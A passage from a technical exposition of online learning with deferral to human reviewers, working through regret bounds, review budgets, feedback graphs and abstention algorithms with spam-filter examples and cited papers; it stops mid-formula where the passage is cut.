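This division, which researchers call importance weighting, keeps the estimates unbiased, just as it does when AppleTree estimates the proportion of harmful messages. If α never changes, the division only rescales every estimate, and one could adjust η instead. It is essential when the probability varies from case to case, as it does for the learners in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023). These learners combine the predictions of several experts, set the probability of asking for a label from the experts' weights and current predictions, and divide each observed loss by the probability at that moment.

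Unbiased estimates can still be very noisy. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) shows that the average square of an estimate is the squared loss divided by the probability of observing it. If the loss is 1 and the filter defers with probability α = 0.01, the estimate is 100 after a deferral and 0 otherwise. Its average square is 100 and its variance is 99, while a filter that saw every label would not have this noise. Over T = 1,000,000 messages, the random error in an answer's estimated total loss can reach about √(T/α), or 10,000.

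The best α balances this noise against the loss from consulting. Deferrals add at most cαT to the regret. With N answers, the noise raises the full-information bound from √(T ln(N)/2) to √(T ln(N)/(2α)). Both terms are of order T^(2/3) when α is near T^(−1/3). For a million messages, two answers, c = 1 and α = 1%, deferrals add at most 10,000 and the second term is about 5,900, so the best achievable worst-case regret in this game is at most about 15,900. It is at least 3,750.

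Alon and colleagues' algorithm, Exp3.G, works in this way for a much wider family of games. With three actions, one of which reveals everything, and a million rounds, its settings make it defer with a probability of at least about 1% in each round. At that minimum rate, one label lowers the weight of the wrong answer by about 1%, so the counts of harmful and harmless labels must differ by more than 200 before one answer has ten times the weight of the other.

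A system that doesn't know the total number of messages, T, in advance can lower its deferral rate in proportion to t^(−1/3) after t messages. If the rate equals t^(−1/3), the system defers 10% of the time around the thousandth message and 1% around the millionth, by which point it has consulted the human about 15,000 times. Tsuchiya and Ito adjust the rate more finely. They split regret into a stability term, which grows as exploration becomes rarer, a bias term, which is the loss from forced exploration, and a penalty term, which comes from the method's resistance to moving away from its starting weights. Their algorithm sets its exploration and learning rates so that the three terms stay matched from round to round.

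### Why the timing has to be random

If the messages are independent, the learner can instead defer the first 10,000 and then commit to the better answer. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs* (2016) sketches the proof for games with N actions. The learner explores for about N/ε² rounds, picks the action that looks best, and loses at most about ε per round afterwards. Setting ε near (N/T)^(1/3) gives the T^(2/3) rate again.

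Consulting only in an initial phase can fail completely against an adversary. Suppose the first 10,000 messages are harmless and the remaining 990,000 are harmful. At c = 1, the filter loses 10,000 on its consultations, commits to allowing every message, and loses another 990,000 without further feedback. Blocking everything would have lost 10,000, so the regret is 990,000. Deferring every hundredth message has the same weakness, because an adversary who knows the schedule can make only those messages harmless.

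Random deferral avoids this because the reviewed messages are a fair sample of the whole stream, however its composition changes over time. But the proofs require the stream to be fixed in advance, so they don't cover spammers who change their messages in response to what gets through.

### Independent cases with a clear winner

The T^(2/3) rate applies even without a hostile opponent, because the two streams in the lower bound are sequences of independent messages. They are hard because their imbalance shrinks as T grows. If the gap between the answers is fixed, the number of consultations needs to grow only as the logarithm of T.

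If each message in a stream is harmful with probability 40%, allowing a message loses 0.4 on average and blocking it loses 0.6, so the gap, Δ, is 0.2. The chance that a majority of n labels favors the worse action falls exponentially in n. If the filter always stops after the same number of labels, its chance of choosing wrongly is fixed, so the expected extra loss over T messages grows in proportion to T. About 2 ln(T)/Δ² labels are enough to reduce that chance to 1/T.

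*Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2015) shows that about this many consultations are also necessary. Its lower bound applies to algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every independent stream, which must collect observations in proportion to ln T divided by a Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the 40% stream, this comes to about 690 consultations for a million messages and 1,030 for a billion, compared with 10,000 and a million in the worst case. At c = 1, the 690 consultations add only about 400 to the filter's loss.

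The advantage disappears when the two answers are almost equally good. For a stream that is 49% harmful, the same calculation gives 69,000 consultations for a million messages. A filter that tossed a coin for every message and never consulted anyone would make only 10,000 more mistakes than one that always gave the better answer. In this case it is better to stop consulting before being sure which answer is better, as an algorithm with a good worst-case guarantee does.

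An operator usually doesn't know whether a system will face independent cases or an adversary, and Tsuchiya and Ito's algorithm works without this information. Ignoring factors that depend on the game, its regret is of order log T/Δ² on independent cases and T^(2/3) against an adversary. In ordinary bandit problems the first bound is of order log T/Δ, because trying the worse action there loses only Δ instead of a fixed amount. The algorithm's guarantee also covers intermediate streams, such as independent cases of which an adversary has corrupted a limited number.

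*Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2020) describes another method for independent observations, which has no exploration rate to tune. It chooses action probabilities that minimise the squared estimated regret divided by the expected information gain. In the base game, answering gives no information, so the method defers with a probability of about g/k, where g is a cautious estimate of how much the current best answer may be losing. In a nearly balanced stream, g is about 1/√n after n labels, so the number of consultations grows as (t/k)^(2/3). Once the labels clearly favour one answer, g falls and so does the deferral rate.

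### Streams with little variation

Sequences that vary little fall between independent cases and arbitrary ones. Mitra and Gopalan (2019), in *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning*, measure the variation by a quantity Q*. They take the loss of the best answer in each round, subtract its average over all T rounds, and add up the squares. In games with a revealing action, their algorithm has regret of order (Q*T)^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. Since Q* can't exceed T, the rate is never worse than T^(2/3), and it falls to √T when Q* is about √T.

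With losses of 0 or 1, Q* equals T × p(1 − p), where p is the best answer's error rate. If half the messages in a stream of a million are harmful, Q* is 250,000 and the formula gives about 6,300. It gives 3,600 if 5% are harmful, and 1,000 if only 1,000 messages are. A lower but constant error rate therefore reduces regret by a constant factor, and the exponent changes only if errors become rarer as the stream grows. With graded losses, Q* can be small even when the best answer's losses are large, provided they are about the same each time.

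The algorithm still defers with a fixed probability α, but applies importance weighting only to its prediction errors. It keeps a small random sample of past losses, predicts each answer's loss from that answer's average in the sample, and uses the prediction as its estimate in rounds without a label. After a deferral, it divides the difference between the actual loss and the prediction by α and adds the result to the prediction. For example, if α is 0.01 and the predicted loss for allowing a message is 0.05, the estimate after a deferral is −4.95 when the message is harmless (a loss of 0) and 95.05 when it is harmful (a loss of 1). Averaged over the random choice to defer, the estimate equals the actual loss in both cases, and the noise is small as long as the predictions are close to the actual losses.

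The exponent improves, but the constants are large. Mitra and Gopalan's proof requires a learning rate of at most 1/(162K), where K is the number of answers. With two answers, a million messages and c = 1, that limit keeps their bound above 137,000 for every value of Q*, while the bound for plain random deferral is 15,900. By the same arithmetic, their bound becomes the better one only at around ten trillion messages, even for a stream with hardly any variation. The algorithm may well perform better than its bound, but the theorem is no reason to prefer it at ordinary scales. The algorithm also needs Q* to set its learning rate, and Mitra and Gopalan leave open whether it could do without. They prove a similar result for all hard games, but there the bound depends on the variation of every action, not just the best one.

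### The same rate in feedback graphs

The T^(2/3) rate also appears in work on feedback graphs. In these graphs, Alon and colleagues draw an arrow from one action to another if playing the first reveals the loss of the second. An action is strongly observable if playing it reveals its own loss, or if every other action reveals that loss. It is weakly observable if neither condition holds but some action still reveals its loss. One of their named examples, in which a single revealing action always loses 1, is the base game at c = 1. Only deferral reveals the losses of allowing and blocking, so both are weakly observable.

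If every action is observable but at least one is only weakly observable, minimax regret is of order δ^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Here δ is the size of the smallest set of actions that together reveal the losses of all weakly observable actions. One overseer who can judge every answer gives δ = 1. If instead there are eight specialists who can each judge only their own group of answers, δ is 8 and the regret roughly doubles. The proof resembles the argument with two streams, except that the learner needs about 1/ε² observations from each of about δ sources, or about δ/ε² in total.

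If every answer also reveals its own loss, for instance because users report each mistake, all the actions become strongly observable and regret falls to order √T. If even one answer lacks this feedback, regret returns to order T^(2/3), assuming the losses of different answers are unrelated. In the two-label filter they are related, because learning whether either answer was wrong reveals the label and hence both losses. Reliable complaints about wrongly blocked messages would therefore be enough to bring regret down to order √T.

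Alon and colleagues also let the feedback graph change from round to round. If the learner sees the current graph before acting, the rate stays the same, with δ averaged over the rounds. If the learner sees the graph only after acting, it may have to guess which action will be informative, and the factor δ^(1/3) can rise to the cube root of the number of actions. This could happen if only one reviewer in a pool is competent on any given case and the system can't tell in advance which one. With 64 actions, the regret would be about four times as large as with one reviewer who is always competent.

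## What happens when deferral is capped or removed

Review teams often have a fixed number of hours, so an operator may limit how many cases a system can defer instead of penalizing each deferral. If the filter in the base game can defer at most m of its T messages, its worst-case regret is of order T/√m when m is small. If it can't defer at all, its worst-case regret is T/2, and no algorithm does better than tossing a coin for every message. Some systems end up in much the same position even while the overseer is available, because they stop deferring after a few answers that happened to be right.

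### A fixed number of reviews

Label-efficient prediction is the usual model of a cap on deferral. The learner may request at most m labels, and requests don't add to its loss, so it can use all m. When each consultation does add to the loss, the learner has to work out how many labels are worth requesting.

*Prediction Learning and Games*, a textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), analyses a learner that requests each label with probability m/T and updates its weights as the random deferral algorithm does. Its expected regret against the best of N answers is at most T√(2 ln N/m). Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had already shown that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The textbook proves that, with two answers, every algorithm has a regret of at least 0.14T/√m on some stream. The figures for a million messages are as follows.

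| Reviews allowed (m) | T/√m | T/√m per message | Lower bound for any algorithm | Upper bound for the textbook's learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,400 | 11,800 |
| 1,000 | 31,600 | 0.03 | 4,400 | 37,200 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.10 | 14,000 | 118,000 |

Cutting the budget from 10,000 reviews to 100 raises the regret tenfold. If each review were penalized as heavily as an error, the filter would request about 10,000 reviews even without a cap, so a cap at that level would have little effect.

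The lower bound again comes from two streams that are hard to tell apart. With 100 reviews, the proof uses one stream in which 47.5% of messages are harmful and another in which 52.5% are. Even after seeing all 100 labels, any learner has at least a 28% chance of giving the worse answer to each message, averaged over the two streams. The worse answer adds 0.05 to the expected loss, so the expected extra loss is at least 0.014 per message, or 14,000 over the million messages.

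The N answers can also be N rules for choosing an answer. The number of reviews needed for a given guarantee is proportional to ln N, so competing with the best of 1,024 rules takes ten times as many reviews as competing with the better of two.

Requesting labels with probability m/T keeps to the cap only on average, so a filter with a budget of 1,000 would exceed it about half the time. The textbook's remedy is to aim slightly lower. A filter that aims for 906 reviews stays within 1,000 with at least 98.75% probability. The theorem behind this figure also covers senders who adapt to the filter's past behaviour, but it compares the filter only with the best fixed answer on the messages that actually arrived. That comparison leaves out the harm from spam that a careless filter attracts. The theorem's constants are also large. With 95% probability, it limits regret to about 150,000 for 10,000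 reviews and 480,000 for 1,000, and the second limit is almost useless for a million messages.

If one answer is always right, regret falls roughly as 1/m instead of 1/√m. Mitra and Gopalan show that low variation also helps under a cap. In their example, where the budget and the variation of the best answer's losses are both about √T, regret falls from order T^(3/4) to about √T. As with their result for priced reviews, the constants in the bound cancel the gain at ordinary scales. For two answers, a million messages and 1,000 reviews, the bound exceeds four million.

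The learners in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* request labels as needed to keep regret optimal, so they may exceed a small budget. By the lower bound above, regret of order √T requires a number of labels proportional to T on the hardest streams.

Over an endless stream, a system can keep learning even if reviews become extremely rare. The textbook proves that the average regret per case can shrink to zero if the number of labels after n cases grows faster than log n × log log n. With base-2 logarithms, that product is only about 86 at a million cases and 147 at a billion. But the theorem describes only the limit, and a filter with 86 labels after a million messages would still have a worst-case regret of at least 15,000.

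### When the review also settles the case

In label-efficient prediction, the learner answers before it sees the label, so asking for the label can't prevent an error in that answer, whereas deferring to a human can.

Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, add this benefit to a capped model. Their example is a platform that can send at most a fixed number of posts to human reviewers. Each query reveals the best action for the current case before the learner acts, and the learner gets feedback only on the cases it queried. With m queries, minimax regret is of order

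min{T/√m, T²/m²}.

The two expressions are equal at m = T^(2/3), which is 10,000 reviews for a million cases. Below that, the overseer's decisions don't affect the rate, and the figures in the table keep their order of magnitude. The decisions make a large difference when there are more reviews. With 100,000, for example, T/√m is about 3,200, while T²/m² is 100.

This is because the learner can do better than the benchmark on reviewed cases. If the best fixed answer is wrong 40% of the time, 100,000 randomly chosen reviews avoid about 40,000 of its errors, which more than offsets the errors the learner makes before it knows which answer is best. An opponent can keep this gain small only by making the best fixed answer hard to beat on almost every case. The losses are then less noisy, so the learner needs fewer labels to find that answer.

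Russo and colleagues prove their lower bound using cases where both actions are right or both are wrong. In the two-label filter, exactly one answer is right, so their proof doesn't apply, and further work might improve the filter's T²/m² guarantee.

The same paper also studies a learner that sees the losses of all actions in every round and can still query the best action m times. Its regret over T rounds is of order min{√T, T/m}. With a million rounds and 10,000 queries, that is about 100, compared with 10,000 when feedback comes only from the queries. At this budget, nearly all the regret of a learner that relies on queries for feedback comes from not seeing the losses in the other rounds.

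### Using the budget early or evenly

As with priced consultations, a filter whose cases are drawn independently from an unchanging distribution can make all its reviews first and then commit to one answer. Russo and colleagues show that under a cap this method achieves their best rate, up to factors that are logarithmic or depend on the number of actions. It also lets the filter use the information sooner, whereas a filter that spreads 1,000 reviews evenly over a million messages has seen only about ten labels by the 10,000th message.

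If the stream can change, they instead spread the queries at random over the whole stream. Suppose the first 400,000 messages are 20% harmful, the remaining 600,000 are 80% harmful, and the filter can request 1,000 reviews. The following counts ignore chance variation and the reviewed messages.

| Method | Errors |
|---|---|
| Review the first 1,000 messages, then allow everything | 560,000 |
| Block everything (the best fixed answer) | 440,000 |
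| Review one message in 1,000 at random and follow the majority of all labels | 440,000 |
| Review one message in 1,000 at random and follow the majority of the last 50 labels | 215,000 |
| Switch from allowing to blocking exactly when the stream changes | 200,000 |

When the reviews come early, the filter has a regret of 120,000. Spacing them evenly brings its regret to about zero, but it still makes 240,000 more errors than a filter that switches when the stream changes. By then it has collected about 320 harmless labels and 80 harmful ones, and it needs 400 more labels to reverse that majority. Collecting them takes 400,000 messages, during which it keeps allowing mail that is mostly harmful. If it counts only its last 50 labels, it needs about 25 new ones to reverse the majority.

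Forgetting old labels discards useful evidence when the stream is stable. A majority of 50 labels is reliable when the split is 20% to 80%, but it will often be wrong at 49% to 51%. The right window depends on how often and how much the stream changes, which the operator may not know. A reasonable compromise is to use part of the budget at the start to choose an answer and spread the rest over the stream to check whether that answer still works.

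### No overseer at all

If the overseer is unavailable from the start, the filter can only allow or block, and it gets no feedback after either. In one stream of independent messages, each message might be harmful with probability 0.4, so allowing is better. In another, the probability might be 0.6, so blocking is better. The worse answer adds 0.2 to the expected loss each time in both streams.

Let qₜ be the probability that the filter blocks message t. The filter's records are blank in both streams, so qₜ is the same in both. Its expected extra loss on message t is 0.2qₜ in the 40% stream and 0.2(1 − qₜ) in the 60% stream. These add up to 0.2, so in at least one of the streams, the expected extra loss averages at least 0.1 per message over the whole stream, or at least 100,000 over a million messages.

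A filter that tosses a coin loses 0.1 more per message than the better answer in both streams, so no rule has a better worst case for this pair. If instead every message is harmless in one stream and harmful in the other, any filter's extra losses in the two streams add up to 1 per message, so at least one of them averages 0.5 or more. A coin toss never loses more than 0.5 per message beyond the better answer, so minimax regret without an overseer is exactly T/2.

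*Prediction, Learning, and Games* contains an algebraic version of this result, in which each feedback symbol is represented by a number. In a game with two outcomes, apart from trivial cases, average regret can shrink to zero only if every row of the loss matrix is a weighted sum of rows of the feedback matrix. When both answers produce only blanks, each feedback row has two equal entries, and so does any weighted sum of them. The loss row for allowing has the entries 0 and 1, so it is not such a sum, and average regret cannot shrink to zero.

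More computing power or a better learning algorithm doesn't help, because the argument applies to any rule. Visible features don't help either. A filter that can read its messages may detect that more of them contain links, but without labels it can't learn whether those messages are harmful. Prior knowledge does help. If the designer knows that fewer than half the messages are harmful, the filter can allow everything from the first day, though it still learns nothing in operation.

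### Losing the overseer after learning

The filter does better if the overseer leaves after providing some labels. Suppose it gets 100 labels from one of the two streams above and then always gives the majority answer. It has about a 2% chance of picking the worse answer, so its expected extra loss is about 0.004 per message, compared with 0.1 without any reviews. The expected extra loss stays at that level as long as the stream doesn't change.

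The filter's rule can then become outdated without any sign in its records. If it learned to allow messages when 40% of the stream was harmful, and that share later rises to 60%, it loses an average of 0.2 more per message than it would by blocking. Its earlier training now makes it worse than an untrained filter that decides by coin toss, which would lose only 0.1 more than blocking.

The two-stream argument applies again once the overseer leaves. The stream may then stay the same or reverse, and no rule does well in both cases. Keeping the learned answer assumes that the stream will stay the same, and the old labels can't show whether it will. A filter that has used up its budget is in the same position, even if the review team is still working on other things.

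Keeping a few reviews greatly reduces the loss. About 50 labels are usually enough to distinguish a 40% stream from a 60% stream. At one random review per 1,000 messages, the filter would collect 50 labels over 50,000 messages and lose about 10,000 before it corrected itself. Without reviews, it would lose 200,000 over every million messages after the change.

### A system that stops asking

A system can cut off its own feedback while the overseer is still available. For example, a language model might answer a certain type of question correctly 60% of the time. The system can accept the model's answer, with a loss of 1 if it is wrong, or defer to an expert, with a loss of 0.25. Accepting has an expected loss of 0.4, so the system should always defer.

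The system doesn't know the model's accuracy, so it estimates it from the questions it defers. It defers the first question, then accepts whenever the estimate is at least 75%, the accuracy at which accepting and deferring have the same expected loss. With probability 0.6, the model's first answer is correct, which makes the estimate 100%. The system then accepts every later answer, because it gets labels only when it defers and so the estimate never changes. Its expected loss is 0.15 per question higher than if it deferred, or 150,000 over a million questions.

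If the first answer is wrong, the system continues to defer, but three correct answers in a row would bring the average to exactly 0.75 and end the reviews. Across all such possibilities, the probability that the system eventually stops deferring is about 73%. Requiring 20 reviews before it may accept anything reduces this to about 17%, but the error is still permanent when it happens.

A system that defers when it should accept corrects its mistake, because deferring keeps giving it labels. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, so the system should accept, but the first reviewed answer is wrong. On average, the system needs five more reviews before the model's observed accuracy reaches 0.75. Each review adds 0.15 more loss than accepting would, so the total extra loss is 0.75. This is less than the loss from one error, whereas the loss can reach 150,000 if a poor model's first reviewed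 answer happens to be right.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, identify this failure in a system that combines a language model with human experts. Each of the model's answers comes with a confidence level, such as the number of repeated attempts that gave the same answer, and the system has to learn how often the model is right at each level. They warn that a greedy system, which treats its current average as the true accuracy, can overestimate the model's accuracy at a level and stop getting the labels that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm uses a cautious lower estimate instead, and they report that their experiments on mathematical and medical questions show the importance of pessimism under selective feedback.

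Keeping a separate average for each confidence level could make the problem harder to notice. After a lucky start at one level, the system might stop deferring questions there while still deferring many at other levels. The total number of reviews would then look normal, and the accuracy measured in them would give no new information about the level where the errors occur. An operator would have to count recent reviews at each level to find the one that no longer gets any.

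A small rate of random reviews prevents the error from becoming permanent. In the example with 60% accuracy, suppose the system reviews 1% of the answers it would otherwise accept. If the first review is lucky, the system needs about three to seven more labels in expectation before its average falls below 0.75. That takes roughly 330 to 670 questions, at a loss of 50 to 100. The average may rise above the threshold again, but the estimate approaches the true accuracy as labels accumulate, and long runs of mistaken acceptance become rare.

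### When unreviewed answers produce some feedback

The impossibility result depends on the system getting no feedback after it answers. *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) studies a system that does find out how its own decisions turned out. For each case in a stream, the system sees a list of features and chooses whether a fixed machine-learning model or a human expert decides. Each use of the human has a cost, which may vary from case to case, and the total cost can't exceed a budget B. The model costs nothing to use.

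In one version, the system observes only the reward of the decision it used. In another, it also observes how well the model would have done on the cases it gave to the human. Reid and colleagues illustrate the second version with investment, where market data can show afterwards how an alternative portfolio would have performed, if the system's own trades don't move the market much. In both versions, the system gets information about the model whenever the model decides a case.

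The algorithm uses the features to estimate the expected reward of the human and of the model, and the expected cost of the human. It then takes the most favourable values consistent with the data so far and picks the option that looks best after allowing for the budget. This optimism would be dangerous under selective feedback, because a system that overrated its model would accept the model's answers and get no labels to correct the error. Here, the system observes rewards when it uses the model, so it can correct an estimate that was too high.

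The benchmark is the best rule that depends only on the features and stays within the budget on average. Reid and colleagues derive a regret bound from earlier work on bandits with budgets, and report strong results on real datasets for more efficient versions of the algorithm. They motivate the problem with data that shift over time, but their formal model assumes the cases come from a fixed distribution and the relation between features and rewards never changes. It therefore doesn't describe a model whose accuracy declines on the same kinds of cases.

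When the deferral budget runs out, the system can still detect that the model is getting worse, but the model has to make every decision. The system can raise an alarm but can't act on the problem itself.

*MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the system several actions of its own, so it can keep improving without the expert.

1. It calculates the range of expected rewards that each action could have, given the data so far, and picks the action with the highest upper limit.
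2. If the range for that action is at least as wide as a threshold Δ, it calls the expert, who takes over the decision.
3. If the range is narrower, it takes the action itself and observes the reward.

The expert can provide three kinds of feedback. The system may receive only the expert's choice, as when a doctor takes over a patient's care and the system never receives the outcome. It may receive both the choice and the resulting reward. Or the expert may predict the reward of every action, which gives the system the most information but takes the most effort.

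The expert's choice alone doesn't give the algorithm a reward value, so Su and colleagues assume that the expert picks each action with probability proportional to e^(α × expected reward), which makes better actions more likely. If α is 4 and the expert chooses between two actions with expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.4, the expert picks the better one about 88% of the time. The algorithm can infer the likely rewards from many such choices. It keeps one set of reward estimates that fit the expert's choices and another that fit the observed rewards, and uses only the estimates in both sets.

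As the ranges narrow, the algorithm calls the expert less often. Su and colleagues prove guarantees on regret and the number of calls. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the expert and algorithm together outperform fully automated decisions. They also report that performance stays high when expert feedback is limited or noisy, as long as the threshold suits the application.

Without the expert, the algorithm would become an ordinary bandit algorithm, trying uncertain actions itself and learning from the rewards. It would still learn, but it would lose protection because it would have to learn about risky actions by taking them. In medicine or driving, this may be a good reason to stop the system when no expert is available.

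People can disagree about whether an application gives this kind of feedback. Reid and colleagues use content moderation as an example in which the system observes the reward of its own decision. Lykouris and Weng assume that only reviewed posts get labels, which seems closer to the truth for a harmful post that nobody reports.

Partial reports can be enough if their frequency is known. Suppose the base game has no overseer, but 1% of the harmful messages that the filter allows lead to a complaint. After 20,000 allowed messages, the expected number of complaints is about 80 in the 40% stream and 120 in the 60% stream, so the filter could usually distinguish the two. If the complaint rate is unknown, 80 complaints could also come from a 60% stream in which about 0.67% of harmful messages lead to a complaint. Reviews of a random sample of allowed messages can establish the rate while the overseer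 is available. After that, the filter depends on users continuing to complain at the same rate, and it has to keep allowing some messages because blocked messages produce no complaints of this kind.

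## Competing with a rule that itself defers

A filter that can read its messages might allow low-risk messages, block obvious scams and send the rest to the overseer. The natural benchmark is then the best such rule, which itself defers on some messages, rather than a single answer for the whole stream. Gangrade and colleagues use this benchmark and show that a learner can keep both its mistakes and its deferrals beyond the benchmark's to about √T. Their result assumes that the benchmark rule never makes a mistake, which is a strong condition.

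### When some rule is always right

The method grew out of an easier problem, which Li, Littman and Walsh study in *Knows What It Knows* (2008). Their learner may say "I don't know" but must not give a wrong answer. It sees the label only when it says "I don't know", so the feedback is the same as in the deferral game. They assume that one rule on a known list is right about every case (the realisable setting).

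As in apple tasting with a perfect rule, their enumeration algorithm keeps only the rules that fit the labels so far. It answers when those rules agree. Otherwise it defers, and the label it receives rules out at least one of them. With N rules, it defers at most N − 1 times and makes no mistakes. In one of their examples, one regular at a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second regular, the peacemaker, is there too. With 20 regulars, there are 380 possible pairs of fighter and peacemaker, so the algorithm defers on at most 379 evenings and predicts the rest correctly, although the regulars can form over a million different groups.

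A filter that must never be wrong may have to defer many times when the list of possible rules is long. Suppose exactly one of a million possible messages is harmful, so that there are a million possible rules, one for each message. The filter has to defer every new message until it finds the harmful one. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show that if k mistakes are allowed, (k + 1)N^(1/(k+1)) deferrals are enough for N rules. For a million rules and five mistakes, that is 60. But their learner sees the label after every answer. Under selective feedback, a filter that wrongly allowed the harmful message would not find out, as in apple tasting.

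Infinite classes of rules can also be a problem, even when the cases are random. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) reports that a learner that never errs can keep its deferrals growing more slowly than T only if the class has a finite star number. Rules with a single cut-off on a scale have a star number of 2, and the learner then defers at most about 2 log T times. The star number is infinite for rules that mark everything between two cut-offs as harmful.

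The assumption of a perfect rule is the larger obstacle in practice. Two messages with the same wording may come from a friend and from a thief using the friend's account, and no rule that sees only the wording can be right about both. Li and colleagues do treat noisy labels, but their learner aims only to estimate the probability of harm. For a single kind of case, it stops deferring after about 740 deferrals, when its estimate is within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If half of the messages with the same wording are harmful, that estimate doesn't help the filter decide which ones to block, so the filter should keep sending them to the overseer.

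### A benchmark without mistakes

Gangrade and colleagues start with a finite list of N rules, each of which either answers a case or defers it, including one that defers every case. The benchmark is the rule that defers least among those that make no mistakes on the actual stream. They measure the learner's mistakes separately from its deferrals beyond the benchmark's.

For example, suppose each message has a risk score from 0 to 100, and each of ten rules allows messages below a cut-off and defers the rest. The cut-offs are 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90. One message in five with a score between 30 and 40 is a scam, and all other messages are harmless. The benchmark is the rule with a cut-off of 30, because any higher cut-off would allow scams. If 60% of a million messages score below 30, the benchmark defers 400,000. A filter that defers 402,000 messages and allows 300 scams has 2,000 excess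 deferrals and 300 mistakes.

Keeping the scores separate prevents a filter from offsetting many mistakes with few deferrals. In the example, allowing everything would give an excess of −400,000. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) describes the goal as jointly minimising mistakes and label queries, but Gangrade and colleagues don't penalise the learner for deferrals that the benchmark also makes.

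The opponent may choose each case after seeing all the learner's previous decisions. As when reviews are capped, the comparison covers only the messages that actually arrived.

### The versioned uniform explorer

Their main algorithm, the versioned uniform explorer, works as follows.

1. It starts with all N rules and a review probability p.
2. For each case, it looks up what every surviving rule would do.
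3. If the survivors all choose the same action, it takes that action.
4. Otherwise it defers with probability p, and removes every rule that would have answered this case wrongly.
5. If it does not defer in step 4, it gives an answer that at least one survivor would give.

The learner can safely remove a rule after one mistake because the benchmark makes no mistakes and so is never removed. The learner also keeps rules that would have deferred.

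In the example with risk scores, the rules with cut-offs of 40 or more would allow a message with a score of 35 and the others would defer it, so the filter sends it for review with probability p and otherwise allows it. Once a review finds a scam with a score in the 30s, the filter discards all six rules with cut-offs of 40 or more. From then on it defers every message with a score of 30 or more, as the benchmark does.

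The filter also continues to review a random share p of the messages it could allow. The rule that defers everything never makes a mistake, so it never drops out, and the remaining rules never all agree on an answer. This protects the filter from the failure in the previous section, where a system stopped asking after a lucky start.

### Why mistakes stay limited

The limit on deferrals follows from the steps. The filter defers either because all survivors would, in which case the benchmark defers too, or because of a random review. Only the random reviews can make the filter defer more often than the benchmark, and there are at most pT of them on average.

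Every mistake the filter makes is also a mistake by some surviving rule. Whenever a surviving rule is wrong, the filter reviews the case with probability p and, if it does, removes the rule. A rule therefore survives W errors with probability (1 − p)^W. At p = 1%, that is 37% after 100 errors and 0.7% after 500, and a rule makes at most 99 undetected errors on average. An adaptive opponent can't improve a rule's chances of surviving, because it has to choose each case before the filter randomly decides whether to review it.

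Adding up over the N − 1 rules that can err, the filter makes at most (N − 1)/p mistakes on average. Gangrade and colleagues prove a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

mistakes ≤ 9N ln(2N/δ)/p,

excess deferrals ≤ pT + √(2p(1 − p)T ln(2/δ)) + 2 ln(2/δ).

The choice p = √(N/T) makes both limits of order √(NT), up to a logarithmic factor.

For ten rules, a million messages and δ = 0.05, this choice gives p = 0.32%. The filter makes at most about 3,200 excess deferrals on average, and the second formula limits them to about 3,300. The limit on mistakes is about 170,000, or 17% of all messages, which is of little use to an operator who wants almost no mistakes.

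Most of that number comes from the constants. Gangrade and colleagues use a general inequality for adaptive sequences, which contributes a factor of 8. Calculating directly with (1 − p)^W gives about 19,000 mistakes at the same confidence. Even this figure allows for every rule going undetected for an unusually long time, and the average number of mistakes is at most about 2,800. The same calculation for other values of p gives the following limits.

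| Review probability p | Average excess deferrals, at most | Average mistakes, at most | Theorem's limit on mistakes (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 539,000 |
| 0.32% | 3,200 | 2,800 | 170,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 890 | 54,000 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 81 | 5,400 |

An operator can choose p by weighing the harm of a mistake against the burden of a review. If one mistake is as bad as 100 reviews, p should be about 3%, which gives at most 30,000 excess deferrals and 290 mistakes on average.

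### Why the rate is √T

Gangrade and colleagues note that general results on feedback graphs would suggest a rate of T^(2/3) for this problem. Their learner improves on this rate because it only has to distinguish a flawless rule from a flawed one.

If a rule is wrong on 1% of cases, 300 random reviews have a 95% chance of exposing at least one error, and a single error is enough to eliminate the rule. With n labels, we can catch a rule whose error rate is about 1/n. Comparing two fallible rules requires estimating a small difference, as in the base game, so n labels are enough only if the error rates differ by at least about 1/√n.

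If each review adds 1 to the loss, the total loss for flawless rules is therefore about n + T/n, which is smallest at n = √T. For a million cases, that means 1,000 reviews and a total loss of about 2,000. With the same loss per review, the base game's formula for fallible answers gives a minimum of about 19,000.

How the learner combines the two scores also matters. It could add a fixed penalty for each deferral to a rule's observed mistakes, and gradually lower the weight of rules with high totals. Gangrade and colleagues analyse such an algorithm and get a T^(2/3) bound with standard methods. They suggest that a rule with many errors might keep a large weight because it rarely defers. The versioned explorer avoids this by removing a rule after one observed mistake, however rarely the rule defers.

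### The frontier between mistakes and deferrals

The explorer can vary p to limit mistakes to about T^μ and excess deferrals to about T^(1−μ), for any μ between 0 and 1. If we ignore the number of rules and logarithmic factors, the limits over a million cases could be 1,000 of each or, with a smaller μ, 100 mistakes and 10,000 excess deferrals. No learner can achieve exponents that add up to less than one.

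The proof uses one kind of message and two rules, one that allows it and one that defers it. In the first stream, every message is harmless, so the benchmark allows them all. In the second, each message is harmful with a small probability γ, so the benchmark defers them all as soon as the stream contains a single harmful one. The learner can't distinguish the streams until a review finds a harmful message. If it makes K deferrals on average in the first stream, it makes at least

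γ(e^(−2γK)T − K)

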